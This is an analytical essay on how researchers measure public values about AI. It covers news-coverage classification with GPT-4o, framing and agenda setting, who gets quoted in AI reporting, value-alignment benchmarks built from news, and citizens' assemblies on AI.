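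GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, did the rest of the filtering. When the researchers read 300 articles, they found an effect of AI on people or society in 77% of them. GPT-4o found such an effect in 67% of the full set. On those figures, it discarded about 3,000 more articles than the researchers would have.

The final step removed 8,550 articles that described effects of AI but no harmful ones. It would remove a story about software that helps radiologists spot tumours, for example, unless the story also mentioned a harm. The results can therefore show which harms the news mentions most, but not whether the coverage as a whole is negative or positive about AI. The lists GPT-4o produced at this step were sound for 48 of the 50 articles that the researchers checked.

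### How classifier errors change the results

GPT-4o then sorted each harm into one of seven types, such as misinformation or discrimination. The types came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 existing lists of AI risks. To test the sorting, Allaham and colleagues labelled 300 harms by hand and calculated an F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the items a classifier puts in a category belong there) with recall (how many of the items that belong there it finds):

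F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1. GPT-4o averaged 0.90 across the seven types, which is good for this kind of task. Its lowest score was 0.76, for "human-computer interaction", which covers relying too much on AI and losing control over decisions. This was also the rarest type, appearing in 9.3% of the articles.

An F1 score doesn't show whether a classifier finds too much of something or too little. A score of 0.76 could mean a precision of 0.65 and a recall of about 0.92, in which case GPT-4o put too many harms in the category and the true share is nearer 6.6%. If the two numbers are the other way round, it missed a lot and the true share is about 13%. (This treats each article as if it contained one harm, so it is only a rough guide.)

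Rare categories are especially prone to error because misclassified harms from other categories can make up a large share of their count. Suppose 60 harms in 1,000 are about relying too much on AI, and the classifier wrongly adds just 2% of the other 940. Those 19 false cases would inflate the category by almost a third. The score of 0.76 is also uncertain, because a random sample of 300 harms probably included only about 20 of this type. A legislator can safely conclude that economic harms get more coverage than overreliance, but a difference between 9% in one country and 11% in another is weak evidence that the countries really differ.

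The choice of categories can affect the results even more than errors in sorting. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used GDELT for the same months as the six-country study but covered 27 countries and sorted harms by a different scheme. They found environmental risks in only 1.9% of the articles that reported harms. In the six-country study, "socioeconomic and environmental" harms formed the largest category, at 36%. That category also includes job losses, inequality and weak regulation, so the figure does not show how much of the news was about the energy and water that data centres use. Both samples end in October 2024, so neither covers the past two years.

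GPT-4o also performed much worse on the 27-country scheme, with an average F1 of 0.60. The researchers therefore analysed only the six of its 12 categories in which GPT-4o had found at least 70% of the cases. They were right to leave out unreliable figures, but one of the categories they dropped was "structure and power", so the ranking had no separate category for worries about AI and power, however often journalists wrote about them.

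### Letting software find the categories

Researchers can also have software group the articles, then name the groups themselves. This method is often used to study framing, which is how the selection and emphasis in a story suggest what the problem is, who is to blame and what should be done. The software gives each word in an article a weight, which is high if the word is common in that article and rare in the others. It then groups articles with similar weights. A researcher names each group based on its top words, so a group with "patient", "doctor" and "diagnosis" at the top might be named the "health care" frame.

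Grouping articles by shared vocabulary can reveal a concern that nobody had put on a list. But the researcher still chooses how many groups to make and what to call them, and articles that use the same words can take different points of view. An article that celebrates AI diagnosis and one that warns against it share much of their vocabulary and will probably end up in the same group. As a result, the groups often look more like topics than frames.

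Newer methods also take account of how words relate to each other. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. Their software represented each word as a point in a mathematical space, with words used in similar contexts close together, and then looked for the main themes in that space. They say this can typically produce 100 or 200 coherent topics, while older topic models start to lose coherence at 10 to 20. They also note that people who write newspaper articles and tweets are not representative of the population. They used the topics partly as prompts for interviews with people who work in AI, which seems better than treating them as findings about the public.

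Clustering can miss the distinctions that matter for policy. In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues first tried to cluster the harms, but single clusters contained different kinds of harm, so they went back to sorting by category.

### Mentioning a value and endorsing it

Even if the process included every article in every language and put every harm in the right category, it would only count how often the news mentions each harm. It wouldn't show whether anyone endorses the value at stake, or how much they care about it.

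News outlets mention things for many reasons. A single event, such as the spread of fake nude images of Taylor Swift, can produce hundreds of stories in a week. A value that nearly everyone accepts, such as physical liberty in the United States, may produce no stories until somebody violates it. These studies also count each article once, no matter how many people read it.

A category can combine complaints that rest on opposing views. In the six-country study, "discrimination and toxicity" included both claims that ChatGPT is biased against conservatives and reports of mortgage algorithms that reject applicants of colour. A rise in that category could come from either kind of complaint, and a drafter who responded with a rule against "bias" might not satisfy either group of critics.

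A researcher who uses news coverage to measure public concern must assume that editors choose topics the public already cares about, or that coverage influences what the public cares about. Either assumption may be partly true, but counting articles cannot establish it.

### Training models on values from the news

The difference between mentioning something and endorsing it matters more when news text feeds directly into a model. In *Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models*, Shi, Ju and colleagues (2025) built a test called NaVAB to measure how well models match the values of China, the US, the UK, France and Germany. They started with about 6.1 million news items. Software grouped these into topics, GPT-4 picked out those related to values, and people checked its choices.

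GPT-4 then extracted about 68,500 "value statements", such as ethical claims and policy positions. Roughly three-quarters came from Chinese sources. Half of all the statements are quotations, and Shi and colleagues treat the other half as the outlets' own views.

Not all of these are values. The instructions to GPT-4 included an example answer that said Barack Obama had suffered racial discrimination as a child in Indonesia but remained unmoved. That is a claim about Obama's childhood, which readers could accept or reject whatever they thought about racism.

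Shi and colleagues removed contradictions between statements from the same country. They built a network of linked articles and statements, searched it for loops that contained a conflict, and deleted the statements that departed most from the "dominant" stance. They repeated this five times. If a country's newspapers split 60 to 40 on abortion, a procedure like this will tend to delete the minority's statements. The remaining statements may then appear to show the broad agreement that defines public values only because the researchers deleted the dissenting ones.

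The check on this step was weak. Three volunteers compared 100 statements from each country with one statement about a congresswoman who wanted to restrict abortion. They judged about 1% of the statements to agree with it, none to conflict with it and the rest to be unrelated. Shi and colleagues took this as evidence that they had removed the conflicts. But a statement on an unrelated topic, such as the shortage of black dolls in toy shops, can't conflict with one about abortion, so the volunteers would have found few conflicts even if the procedure had done nothing.

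To test a model, the researchers turned each statement into a question with two possible answers, the original statement and a reversed version. GPT-4 chose the original for 92.5% of the quoted Chinese statements, 91.0% of the American ones and 91.4% of the British ones. One model would be unlikely to choose nearly all the statements if they expressed distinct national values. It is more likely that most of them are uncontroversial, or that the reversed versions sound odd.

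When models answered in their own words and another model judged which version the answer was closer to, the scores roughly halved. GPT-4's score on the quoted Chinese statements fell to 50.9%, about what random guessing would produce. The size of the drop suggests that the two tests measure different things, although Shi and colleagues regard both as reliable because the scores are consistent across countries and models.

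They also used the statements for training, through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer in each pair. The multiple-choice scores of a small version of Meta's Llama model rose by 1.5 to 9.5 percentage points, from near 50%. The largest gain was on the official Chinese statements. These effects are mostly small, but they show that training on statements from the news can shift a model's answers even when no member of the public has endorsed those statements.

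The Chinese statements came from sources including the foreign ministry's website and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The *New York Times* articles came from a dataset labelled 2000 to 2007. The German statements came from a collection that Majstorovic, in *Public Domain Newspapers (German)*, describes as 13 billion words of scanned text from historical newspapers, all out of copyright, so any values found there aren't those of Germans today. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their sources may not capture a nation's core values or the range of its people's views.

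The Sri Lankan project *LKValues* takes a better approach, using a survey to find out which values people endorse and news articles to supply realistic examples of those values. Its researchers first asked 205 people about 51 possible values and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed. They then used GPT-5-Mini to search 73,068 news items from 2009 to 2023 for situations that involved those values.

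The survey was small, though, and people filled it in online. The researchers also calculated its margin of error at 85% confidence rather than the usual 95%, which makes the results look more precise. And a value that 52% of people endorse has much less support than one that nearly everyone endorses. A larger survey could fix most of these ordinary polling problems, but more articles wouldn't fix the problem with NaVAB.

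### Reading the stance as well as the topic

Some researchers try to get endorsement out of the text itself. Stance detection is software that judges whether a text supports a given statement, contradicts it or does neither. Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora*, combined it with a second program that extracts three kinds of claim:

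- **Observations** state something as a fact, such as "the police use facial recognition".
- **Evaluations** judge something, such as "facial recognition is unreliable".
- **Agendas** say what should happen, such as "the police should stop using it".

For each claim, the program also records whether the author holds that view or is reporting someone else's. This record would have helped with NaVAB, because the sentence about Obama would count as an observation. It would also distinguish a newspaper that opposes facial recognition from one that quotes an opponent.

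The stance classifier works better on some texts than on others. Its F1 score was 0.97 on a collection of texts about values, but 0.78 and 0.71 on two sets of tweets. Friedman and colleagues trained their models on paragraphs, so the software doesn't analyze an article as a whole. If a journalist reports a company's claim in one paragraph and refutes it several paragraphs later, the software may record support for the claim.

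Friedman and colleagues also warn against attributing the extracted values to the people who wrote the texts, since a writer may not have intended them. Even perfect stance detection would reveal only the views of journalists and the people they quote. It could show that most editorials about facial recognition oppose it, but finding out whether readers agree would require asking them.

Readers don't agree on which values a text expresses. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from X for 19 basic values, such as tradition, achievement and humility. Everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible thought it expressed concern for all people, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Across all posts, the average correlation between two people's rankings of the values was only 0.20, although everyone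 had been trained and passed a test first. The correlation between GPT-4o's rankings and people's was 0.165.

The figure of 0.20 exaggerates the disagreement. Most posts express few of the 19 values, so most ratings are zero, and a small difference in one rating can change the whole ranking. On the scale from 0 to 6, a typical rater was about 1.1 points from the other raters' average. News articles are also longer and more explicit than posts, so readers might agree more about them.

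But some of the disagreement was systematic. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly people held a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. If the same is true of news, researchers who care strongly about security will find more of it in the articles they label, and a model trained on their labels will repeat the tendency across millions of articles.

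High agreement between a study's own coders doesn't rule this out. In the 27-country study, two of the researchers labelled 1,060 harms separately and agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability score of 0.97. They were sorting types of harm, which is easier than recognising values, and they had developed many of the categories themselves. An F1 score has the same limitation, because it measures how closely the software matches the researchers' labels, not whether other people would have chosen the same labels.

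Epstein and colleagues found that a model could learn these differences. After each person answered 25 questions about sample posts, the model's predictions correlated with that person's ratings at 0.33, better than another person's ratings did. A study of the news could take the simpler precaution of having people with different politics and backgrounds label the same articles, then reporting how much the totals change depending on who did the labeling.

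## Who speaks in AI news, and whether coverage matches public opinion

News text records the views of journalists and the people they quote. Anyone using it to learn about the public needs to know who those people are and whether the public shares their concerns. Media scholars have studied both questions for decades, mostly under the names framing, agenda setting and indexing.

### Framing, agenda setting and indexing

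The American communication scholar Robert Entman gave the best-known account of framing in 1993. He argued that a frame can supply a moral judgement as well as a problem, a cause and a remedy.

Suppose an insurer replaces 200 call-centre workers with a chatbot. A business reporter might describe a firm catching up with its rivals and recommend retraining, while a labour reporter might describe executives choosing to cut wages and recommend compensation. Both stories can be accurate, and software that sorts harms by topic would probably label both "socioeconomic".

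*Media representation of AI in Italy* (Carrer and Chiusi, 2026), a study for the digital rights group Hermes Center, analysed 563 articles that four leading Italian newspapers printed between May and August 2024. All four papers covered AI largely as an economic matter, almost always from the perspective of people who run companies rather than people who work in them. They usually illustrated benefits with real products but described risks as things that might happen one day, a difference that a simple count of risks and benefits would miss.

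Agenda setting is when the amount of news coverage an issue gets affects how important people think it is. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named it in 1972, in a study of the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the main issues were, then compared the answers with the coverage in the news those voters received. The correlation was 0.97. That figure comes from a handful of issues at one moment, so it can't show whether the coverage shaped voters' concerns or reflected them.

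Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, distinguish two levels of agenda setting. News can affect which issues people think about, such as jobs rather than privacy. It can also affect which features of an issue they notice, such as whether job losses come from the technology or from managers' decisions. This second level overlaps with framing.

Indexing is the most worrying of these ideas for anyone who measures public values. In 1990 the political scientist Lance Bennett argued that reporters keep the range of opinion in their stories close to the range they find among officials. His main case was the *New York Times*' coverage of US funding for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Opposition to the funding in the paper rose and fell with opposition in Congress, although polls showed that most Americans were against it. If Bennett is right, a view that most people hold can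 nearly disappear from the news when no official argues for it.

The Italian coverage may be an example of indexing. The European Union adopted its AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, during the months that Carrer and Chiusi studied, yet the four newspapers barely discussed its contents and often treated it as an obstacle to innovation. European officials had finished negotiating the text by then, so indexing would predict little discussion in the press. But Carrer and Chiusi didn't look at earlier months, when officials were still arguing, and editors may have just found the law dull.

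### Who gets quoted

In most AI coverage, officials are a small minority of the people quoted. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) analysed eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. According to the institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was six times as many as used government sources and nearly twice as many as used academics. Elon Musk was mentioned in 12% of the articles.

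Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. Of all the people mentioned, quoted or not, 61% worked in that industry and 3.5% in civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that reporters called industry staff "AI experts" but introduced a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

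German newspapers and magazines quote quite a different mix of people. In *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026) studied how ten of them covered tools such as ChatGPT from November 2022 to April 2024. Of the 1,247 appearances by people quoted on the subject, 30% were by people from business, 30% by people from science and 12% by people from politics.

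This is good evidence against the claim that industry always dominates AI news, but some of the scientists worked in research that depended on organisations with a stake in AI, such as Google DeepMind. When Lüders and colleagues counted these scientists on the business side, the split became 34% to 26%. They warn that some of these organisations may not be companies. Their sample also lacks two of Germany's most influential newspapers, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*.

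Lüders and colleagues had a separate category for "people concerned", who use AI or are affected by it but have no expertise in it. This category included business people as well as ordinary citizens. Just over half of the business people quoted from July to September 2023 were in it, so the user's point of view could come from an entrepreneur who described using ChatGPT at work.

The largest count covers organisations rather than people. García-García, Chaqués-Bonafont and Fernández-i-Marín (2026), in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Echoes of influence’*, used a language model to find every organisation named in 37,954 AI articles from eight newspapers in Italy, Spain, the UK and the US. The percentages below are shares of articles naming at least one organisation of each type.

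| Type of organisation | All eight papers | *The Guardian* | *The Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 88.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Universities and research institutions | 50.2% | 52.8% | 44.7% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 31.5% | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Trade unions | 3.8% | 9.7% | 2.7% |
| Consumer organisations | 0.2% | 0.4% | under 0.05% |

The newspapers named companies about 221,000 times and consumer organisations 101 times. *The Guardian* mentioned trade unions nearly four times as often as *The Times*.

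The 88% figure shows that AI news is mostly about companies, but not that companies control the coverage. An article about a lawsuit against OpenAI has to name OpenAI, for example, but it doesn't have to quote or praise the company. On average, *The Guardian*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* mentioned businesses slightly more negatively than positively, and mentioned trade unions more favorably.

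The difference between naming and quoting may also explain an apparent conflict over Italy. Carrer and Chiusi report a "complete absence" of civil society voices with more radical opinions, while García-García and colleagues found non-governmental organisations in about 24% of articles in two of the same newspapers. A newspaper can mention a non-governmental organisation without reporting its criticisms, and many of these organisations aren't critics of AI. The Hermes Center is itself a civil society group of the kind it found missing. Carrer and Chiusi also found no accounts from people harmed by AI systems, which is a more serious gap for anyone using these newspapers to learn about harms.

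On these counts, Bennett's hypothesis needs some adjustment to fit AI. If reporters follow anyone's range of opinion, they probably follow that of executives and scientists more than that of officials. That range can look wide. Sam Altman of OpenAI has warned that the technology could "go quite wrong", while Google's Sundar Pichai has compared its importance to that of fire. But a debate between chief executives about AI's huge benefits and dangers can easily leave out more immediate concerns, such as whether a call-centre worker will get severance pay.

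### Speaking for oneself and speaking for the public

Elite overrepresentation means that officials, executives and experts make up a larger share of the speakers in news coverage than of the population. How much this distorts a measure of public values depends on whom these elites claim to speak for.

An executive who says that a licensing law would slow her company is speaking for herself. Readers can see that she has a stake in the law, and a researcher can label the quotation "industry" and count it separately.

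If she says that parents want AI in schools, she is making a factual claim about other people. Labelling the quotation "industry" is no longer enough, because software that looks for public concerns may treat her claim as evidence of what parents want. Only a poll, or something like one, could show whether she is right. An official could say just as confidently that Americans want AI to develop faster, although 64% told AP-NORC in October that it was developing too fast.

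Sometimes a claim to speak for everyone is harder to spot. Pichai has called AI "probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on", though most people have not worked on it or been asked whether they wanted to. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, an earlier version of their German study, Lüders, Promies and colleagues find it remarkable that a chief executive presents a technology driven by his own company and others as a project of humanity.

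Campaigners also speak for the public. The German papers quoted Ramona Pop of the consumer organisation VZBV four times. Her organisation exists to represent consumers, so she has a better claim to speak for them than Pichai has to speak for humanity. But a consumer group's staff may want stricter rules than most consumers do.

None of the studies above counts these two kinds of statement separately, although coders could do so fairly easily. They would mark each quotation that says what "people", "users" or "the public" want, and note whether the article includes any evidence for it.

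### Coverage by country

The people who own, write and appear in the news differ from place to place, and so do the AI risks it covers. In Allaham and colleagues' six-country sample, socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 25.9% of the Israeli articles and 15.5% of the Indian ones.

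The gap between South Africa and Israel is too large to be chance. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the South African figure may reflect the importance of social justice there. That's possible, but the *Daily Maverick* dominates the South African articles and the *Jerusalem Post* supplied 71% of the Israeli ones, so the comparison is mostly between two newsrooms, which may differ for reasons that have little to do with their countries.

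About 64% of the articles are American, so the overall ranking of risks mainly reflects American news. Across the whole sample, socioeconomic and environmental risks come first with 36%, ahead of misuse by malicious actors with 33%. But they come first only in the US and South Africa. Misuse comes first in the other four countries, and it leads by 37% to 34% when the American articles are left out.

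### Coverage by political leaning

Allaham and colleagues also compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. About two-thirds of the American articles came from outlets the site rates as left or left-centre, so the results may describe what the American left cares about.

The figures allow a simple test of how much this matters:

| Leaning of outlet | Share of US articles | Articles covering socioeconomic and environmental risks |
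|---|---|---|
| Left | 12.25% | 36.7% |
| Left-centre | 53.4% | 37.7% |
| Least biased | 5.8% | 35.1% |
| Right-centre | 22.6% | 40.2% |
| Right | 5.8% | 25.7% |

The actual US figure is an average in which each group counts in proportion to its number of articles:

(12.25 × 36.7 + 53.4 × 37.7 + 5.8 × 35.1 + 22.6 × 40.2 + 5.8 × 25.7) / 99.85 ≈ 37.3%

If every group counts equally, the result is:

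(36.7 + 37.7 + 35.1 + 40.2 + 25.7) / 5 ≈ 35.1%

Balancing the outlets changes the figure by about two percentage points. Right-biased outlets cover these risks much less, but right-centre outlets cover them more than any other group, which partly cancels the effect. Even if right-biased outlets made up half of the sample, the figure would fall only to about 32%.

The effect on misuse is probably similar. Misuse appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-biased outlets, 36.2% from left-biased ones and 31.1% of US articles overall, which implies an average of about 29.5% for the three groups in the middle. If each of those three is near that average, counting all five groups equally would raise the US figure to about 34%. That would bring misuse close to the socioeconomic category, so balancing could matter when two risks are nearly tied.

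Balancing can't fix a more serious problem, which is that left and right fill the same categories with different stories. Allaham and colleagues give these examples:

| Category | Left-biased outlets | Right-biased outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | AI that promotes extremist content or baseless claims of voter fraud | Government use of AI to push a left-wing agenda |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Police who arrested a pregnant woman after facial recognition wrongly flagged her | Google's Gemini showing America's founders as people of colour |
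| Safety and failures | Chatbot guardrails that users can easily break | AI that escapes human control or wipes out humankind |
| Over-reliance and loss of agency | Doctors who accept AI results without enough scrutiny | Loneliness and weaker human relationships |

The two sides often want opposite things on misuse, as they do on discrimination. Some readers of right-biased outlets would see a rule against promoting political extremism as an example of the misuse they fear. Averaging the two groups more fairly would only make this disagreement harder to see.

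The examples on safety and over-reliance are less partisan. Allaham and colleagues found no politicised language in those categories, and the same person could easily worry about both careless doctors and loneliness.

These are illustrations rather than counts, and the right-biased group is small and unusual. It contains roughly 460 articles, about a quarter of them from NewsBusters, a site that aims to expose left-wing bias in the media. Left-wing bias in chatbots is a natural subject for such a site, so its articles are weak evidence of what most conservatives want from AI.

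### Do people fear what the news covers?

In the six-country sample, over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency got the least coverage of any risk, appearing in 9.3% of articles. But dependence on AI was the second most common of 20 fears in Anthropic's Public Record poll. Fifty-six percent of respondents worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves, compared with 52% who worried about misinformation.

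The comparison has several weaknesses:

- **Dates.** The articles end in October 2024, and YouGov began the survey in November 2025. Newspapers may have written much more about dependence in between.
- **Countries.** The survey covers only Americans. Fortunately the figure for US articles alone is almost the same, at 9.2%.
- **Units.** One number is a share of articles and the other a share of people who were at least "somewhat worried". Subtracting 9 from 56 would be meaningless, and only the rankings are worth comparing.
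- **Categories.** The news category also includes emotional attachment to chatbots and letting AI make important decisions. This should have made it bigger, so the mismatch with the survey is, if anything, understated.

GPT-4o's sorting errors are unlikely to explain the low ranking. Even if the true share were 13%, it would still rank below privacy and security, the next least covered risk in the US, at 14.4%.

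Anthropic reports that dependence was also among the top concerns in its open-ended interviews with Claude users. The fear is therefore not simply a product of the questionnaire, which suggested dependence to people who might not have thought of it.

A likelier explanation is that dependence rarely produces an event for reporters to cover. A wrongful arrest or a round of layoffs happens on a particular day, while a student loses the habit of thinking gradually. People can also develop this fear without reading about AI. Anthropic points out that the most common fears all have precedents in earlier technology, in this case smartphones. Only about a fifth of those who worried about dependence said they would feel significant disruption if AI vanished tomorrow, so many are presumably worried about their future or about other people, such as their children.

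The news and the survey agree more closely on jobs. Socioeconomic and environmental risks got the most news coverage in the US, and job loss was the most common fear in the survey. But the news category includes much besides jobs, so this match is weaker evidence than it appears.

News coverage can also be compared with what laypeople write. Zhou and colleagues collected 21,773 news articles, research press releases, videos and social media posts about the use of language models in health. Journalists and research institutions concentrated on clinical uses, such as helping doctors, while people on TikTok and Reddit wrote more about wellbeing and mental health and mentioned risks less often. People who post about chatbots aren't a fair sample of the public either, but a researcher who read only the news would have underestimated how much attention these people pay to AI as emotional support.

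The tone of coverage can mislead as much as the choice of topics. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to identify the moral of articles from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles about AI were much more likely to teach caution, and an estimated 33% were negative in tone, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions.

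North American newspapers are more negative in general, so their AI coverage doesn't show that North Americans are especially worried about AI. Piper and Pearman also examined 4,000 articles that weren't about AI, and 41% of the North American ones were negative, compared with 15% to 25% elsewhere. Relative to this other coverage, North American articles about AI were fairly positive.

Piper and Pearman then adjusted for tone, and the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. This adjustment probably goes too far, because an article that warns about AI is negative partly because it warns. The comparison with other articles is more convincing. Any study of tone should include such a comparison, for example with the same outlet's coverage of banking or medicine.

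### Evidence that news predicts opinion

Some evidence supports using news. In 2023, Eric Chu, Jacob Andreas, Stephen Ansolabehere and Deb Roy tested the idea directly by further training an existing language model on "media diets", meaning what particular groups of people read, watched or listened to. They then gave the model survey statements with a word missing and compared its predictions with the answers of people who followed those media.

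The models' predictions helped to explain how survey answers about Covid-19 and consumer confidence differed between groups. They worked better for people who followed the news closely, as one would expect if the models had learned about the effect of news rather than general facts about the population.

This is more impressive than a count of articles, because Chu and colleagues checked their results against survey answers. But they needed those surveys to know whether the method worked, and its success on Covid-19 doesn't guarantee that it will work on AI. In early 2020 most people relied almost entirely on the news to learn about the virus, but many people now use a chatbot every day and can judge it for themselves.

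Accurate predictions don't show whether news shapes opinion, either, because people choose news that suits them. If conservatives watch one channel and liberals another, a model trained on each channel will predict its viewers' opinions quite well even if neither channel has changed anyone's mind.

### When stories change minds

Experiments can separate these possibilities, because the researcher decides who sees what. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned participants much more throughout.

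News about extinction therefore changed opinion, but it didn't crowd out other worries the way some critics had feared. This matters for agenda setting, which researchers often measure by asking people to name the most important problem. On that question, one issue can rise only if another falls. When people rate each worry separately, several can rise at once, so a wave of AI stories could make the public more anxious about everything a poll lists.

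*Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports that the slant of news articles also affected how people weighed risks against benefits. The experiment used positive and negative articles about robots that work alongside people in factories. Participants clearly noticed the slant and rated the positive articles more favourably, especially in their emotional reactions. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues on AI and the environment, a positive message reduced support for regulation.

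Counting every article equally ignores the fact that some subjects move people more than others. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. These were not news stories, but if the same holds for news, a hundred articles about children and chatbots could affect public opinion more than a hundred about extinction.

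Experiments like these probably exaggerate the effect of any one story. Participants have to read what the researcher shows them and usually answer questions minutes later, while ordinary readers skip most headlines and forget many of the rest. But real coverage goes on for years, so its effects may add up. The experiments show that news can change opinion on AI, but not how much it has.

If news coverage has changed public opinion at all, it is partly a cause of what it is supposed to measure. Suppose 60% of people worry about losing their jobs to AI, and the figure rises to 64% after a month of stories about layoffs. An analyst who tracks news and an analyst who runs polls would both report growing concern. Their results confirm each other less than they seem to, because the stories caused part of the rise that the poll recorded.

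The people who appear in the news most have the best chance of using this effect. The Reuters Institute found that British outlets regularly covered the industry's promotional events. A company whose launch event leads to many news stories about medical cures may raise the public's hopes for cures a little. If the company then uses news coverage to decide what its model should value, some of the hope it attributes to the public will come from its own publicity.

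Researchers can reduce the problem by tracking whether opinion or coverage changes first. They could question the same people every month, record which outlets each person uses, and code those outlets' AI coverage with the same categories as the questionnaire. If worry about dependence rises before coverage of it does, editors are probably following the public. If worry rises only afterwards, and mostly among people whose outlets ran the stories, the coverage is probably influencing the public.

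## How citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls work, and what they found on AI

Poll respondents and newspaper readers usually judge an AI policy without having studied it. A mini-public gives a small group of people time to study it first. The two main kinds are citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls. Members of a citizens' assembly write recommendations together, with reasons, and vote on them. Participants in a deliberative poll each answer the same questionnaire at the start and at the end, and the organisers publish how the answers changed.

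Someone drafting rules for a chatbot could use a citizens' assembly to look for rules she hasn't thought of, and a deliberative poll to see how support for her own options changes once people know more about them.

### From 7,000 letters to 40 citizens

In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The final report, EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), describes the selection process from beginning to end.

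Assemblies choose their members by lot, a method called sortition. For an assembly on AI in Switzerland, the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses. The organisers sent each one a short questionnaire about AI and asked who would be willing to give up two weekends. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were interested and free on all four days. The 40 members were therefore drawn from about 2.5% of the people invited.

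The organisers set targets for age, sex, education and political position, then adjusted each volunteer's odds of being chosen so that the group would come close to all the targets at once. If too few right-wing people volunteer, for example, each one gets better odds. When someone dropped out, the organisers drew a replacement in the same way.

| | Answered the questionnaire (734) | Willing to attend (177) | Attended (40) |
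|---|---|---|---|
| Has a university-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Politically on the right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Lives in the canton of Vaud, where EPFL is | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The volunteers were better educated, less right-wing and more likely to live nearby than the people who only answered the questionnaire. The weighted lottery partly corrected these differences, but the group was so small that 8.1% of it was only three people.

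The bigger loss came earlier, when about 6,270 people didn't answer. The EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject put off some who felt they knew too little about AI. Balancing the sample can't correct for their absence. If a retired electrician throws the letter away because he dislikes AI, the lottery may replace him with a man of the same age and education who was curious enough to reply. Pollsters who weight an online panel have the same problem.

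Belgium did somewhat better with a panel on AI held during its 2024 presidency of the Council of the European Union. According to the Belgian foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, 1,070 of the 16,200 people invited accepted (6.6%), and the organisers chose 60 of them. An Irish citizens' jury on AI in healthcare started from a narrower pool, because the draw included only people who had already applied. Participedia, a database of public participation projects, reports that the 24 jurors came from 371 detailed applications.

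Defenders of mini-publics can reply that organisers can at least see who is missing if they send everyone a questionnaire beforehand, then compare the people who come with those who answer but stay at home. The Swiss questionnaire also asked how people felt about AI, so the comparison could show whether the volunteers were keener on it than the rest, which would be more useful to know than which canton they live in. But the comparison still leaves out anyone who never answered.

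Small groups can also miss people by chance. In a purely random draw, a minority that makes up 5% of the population would have no member in about 13% of assemblies of 40 (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13) and 29% of juries of 24. Organisers can prevent this by reserving places for any group they think of in advance. The European Commission's citizens' panels reserve a third of their roughly 150 places for people aged 16 to 25, according to the Commission's *People-powered Politics*. This deliberately over-represents the people who will live with the policy longest.

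### Four days of evidence, drafting and votes

The Swiss members spent most of the first day learning. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works, what it takes to build and what Switzerland is doing about it. Two members of parliament then discussed regulation and data security. On the second day the members heard more experts, noted what they had learned and split into workshops to name the issues that mattered most to them. They then voted to narrow these to eight clusters.

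On the third day they merged and cut these down to five. Five working groups, averaging about eight people, then took one issue each and wrote one or two objectives for it. The groups drafted proposals on the last day. The whole assembly debated them, voted where it had to choose, and edited the wording on a large screen.

The result was 20 proposals. Among other things, the members wanted:

- a new federal office for AI and new technologies
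- a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses
- a label that certifies human-made work, and a right for authors to refuse AI the use of theirs
- an independent body to audit whether AI tools and their users meet ethical standards
- more public money for sports clubs, scouts, theatre and other activities that bring people together

A pollster probably wouldn't have thought to ask about scouts. The earlier questionnaire listed six possible problems with AI: hacking, deepfakes, lost privacy, uncontrollable systems, job losses and bias. It left out dependence on AI and the loss of human contact, which made up a large part of one of the members' five issues. Many Americans share this fear, but newspapers rarely cover it. Bourdieu complained that polls impose the questions of people in power, and letting an assembly set its own agenda is a good way to address that complaint.

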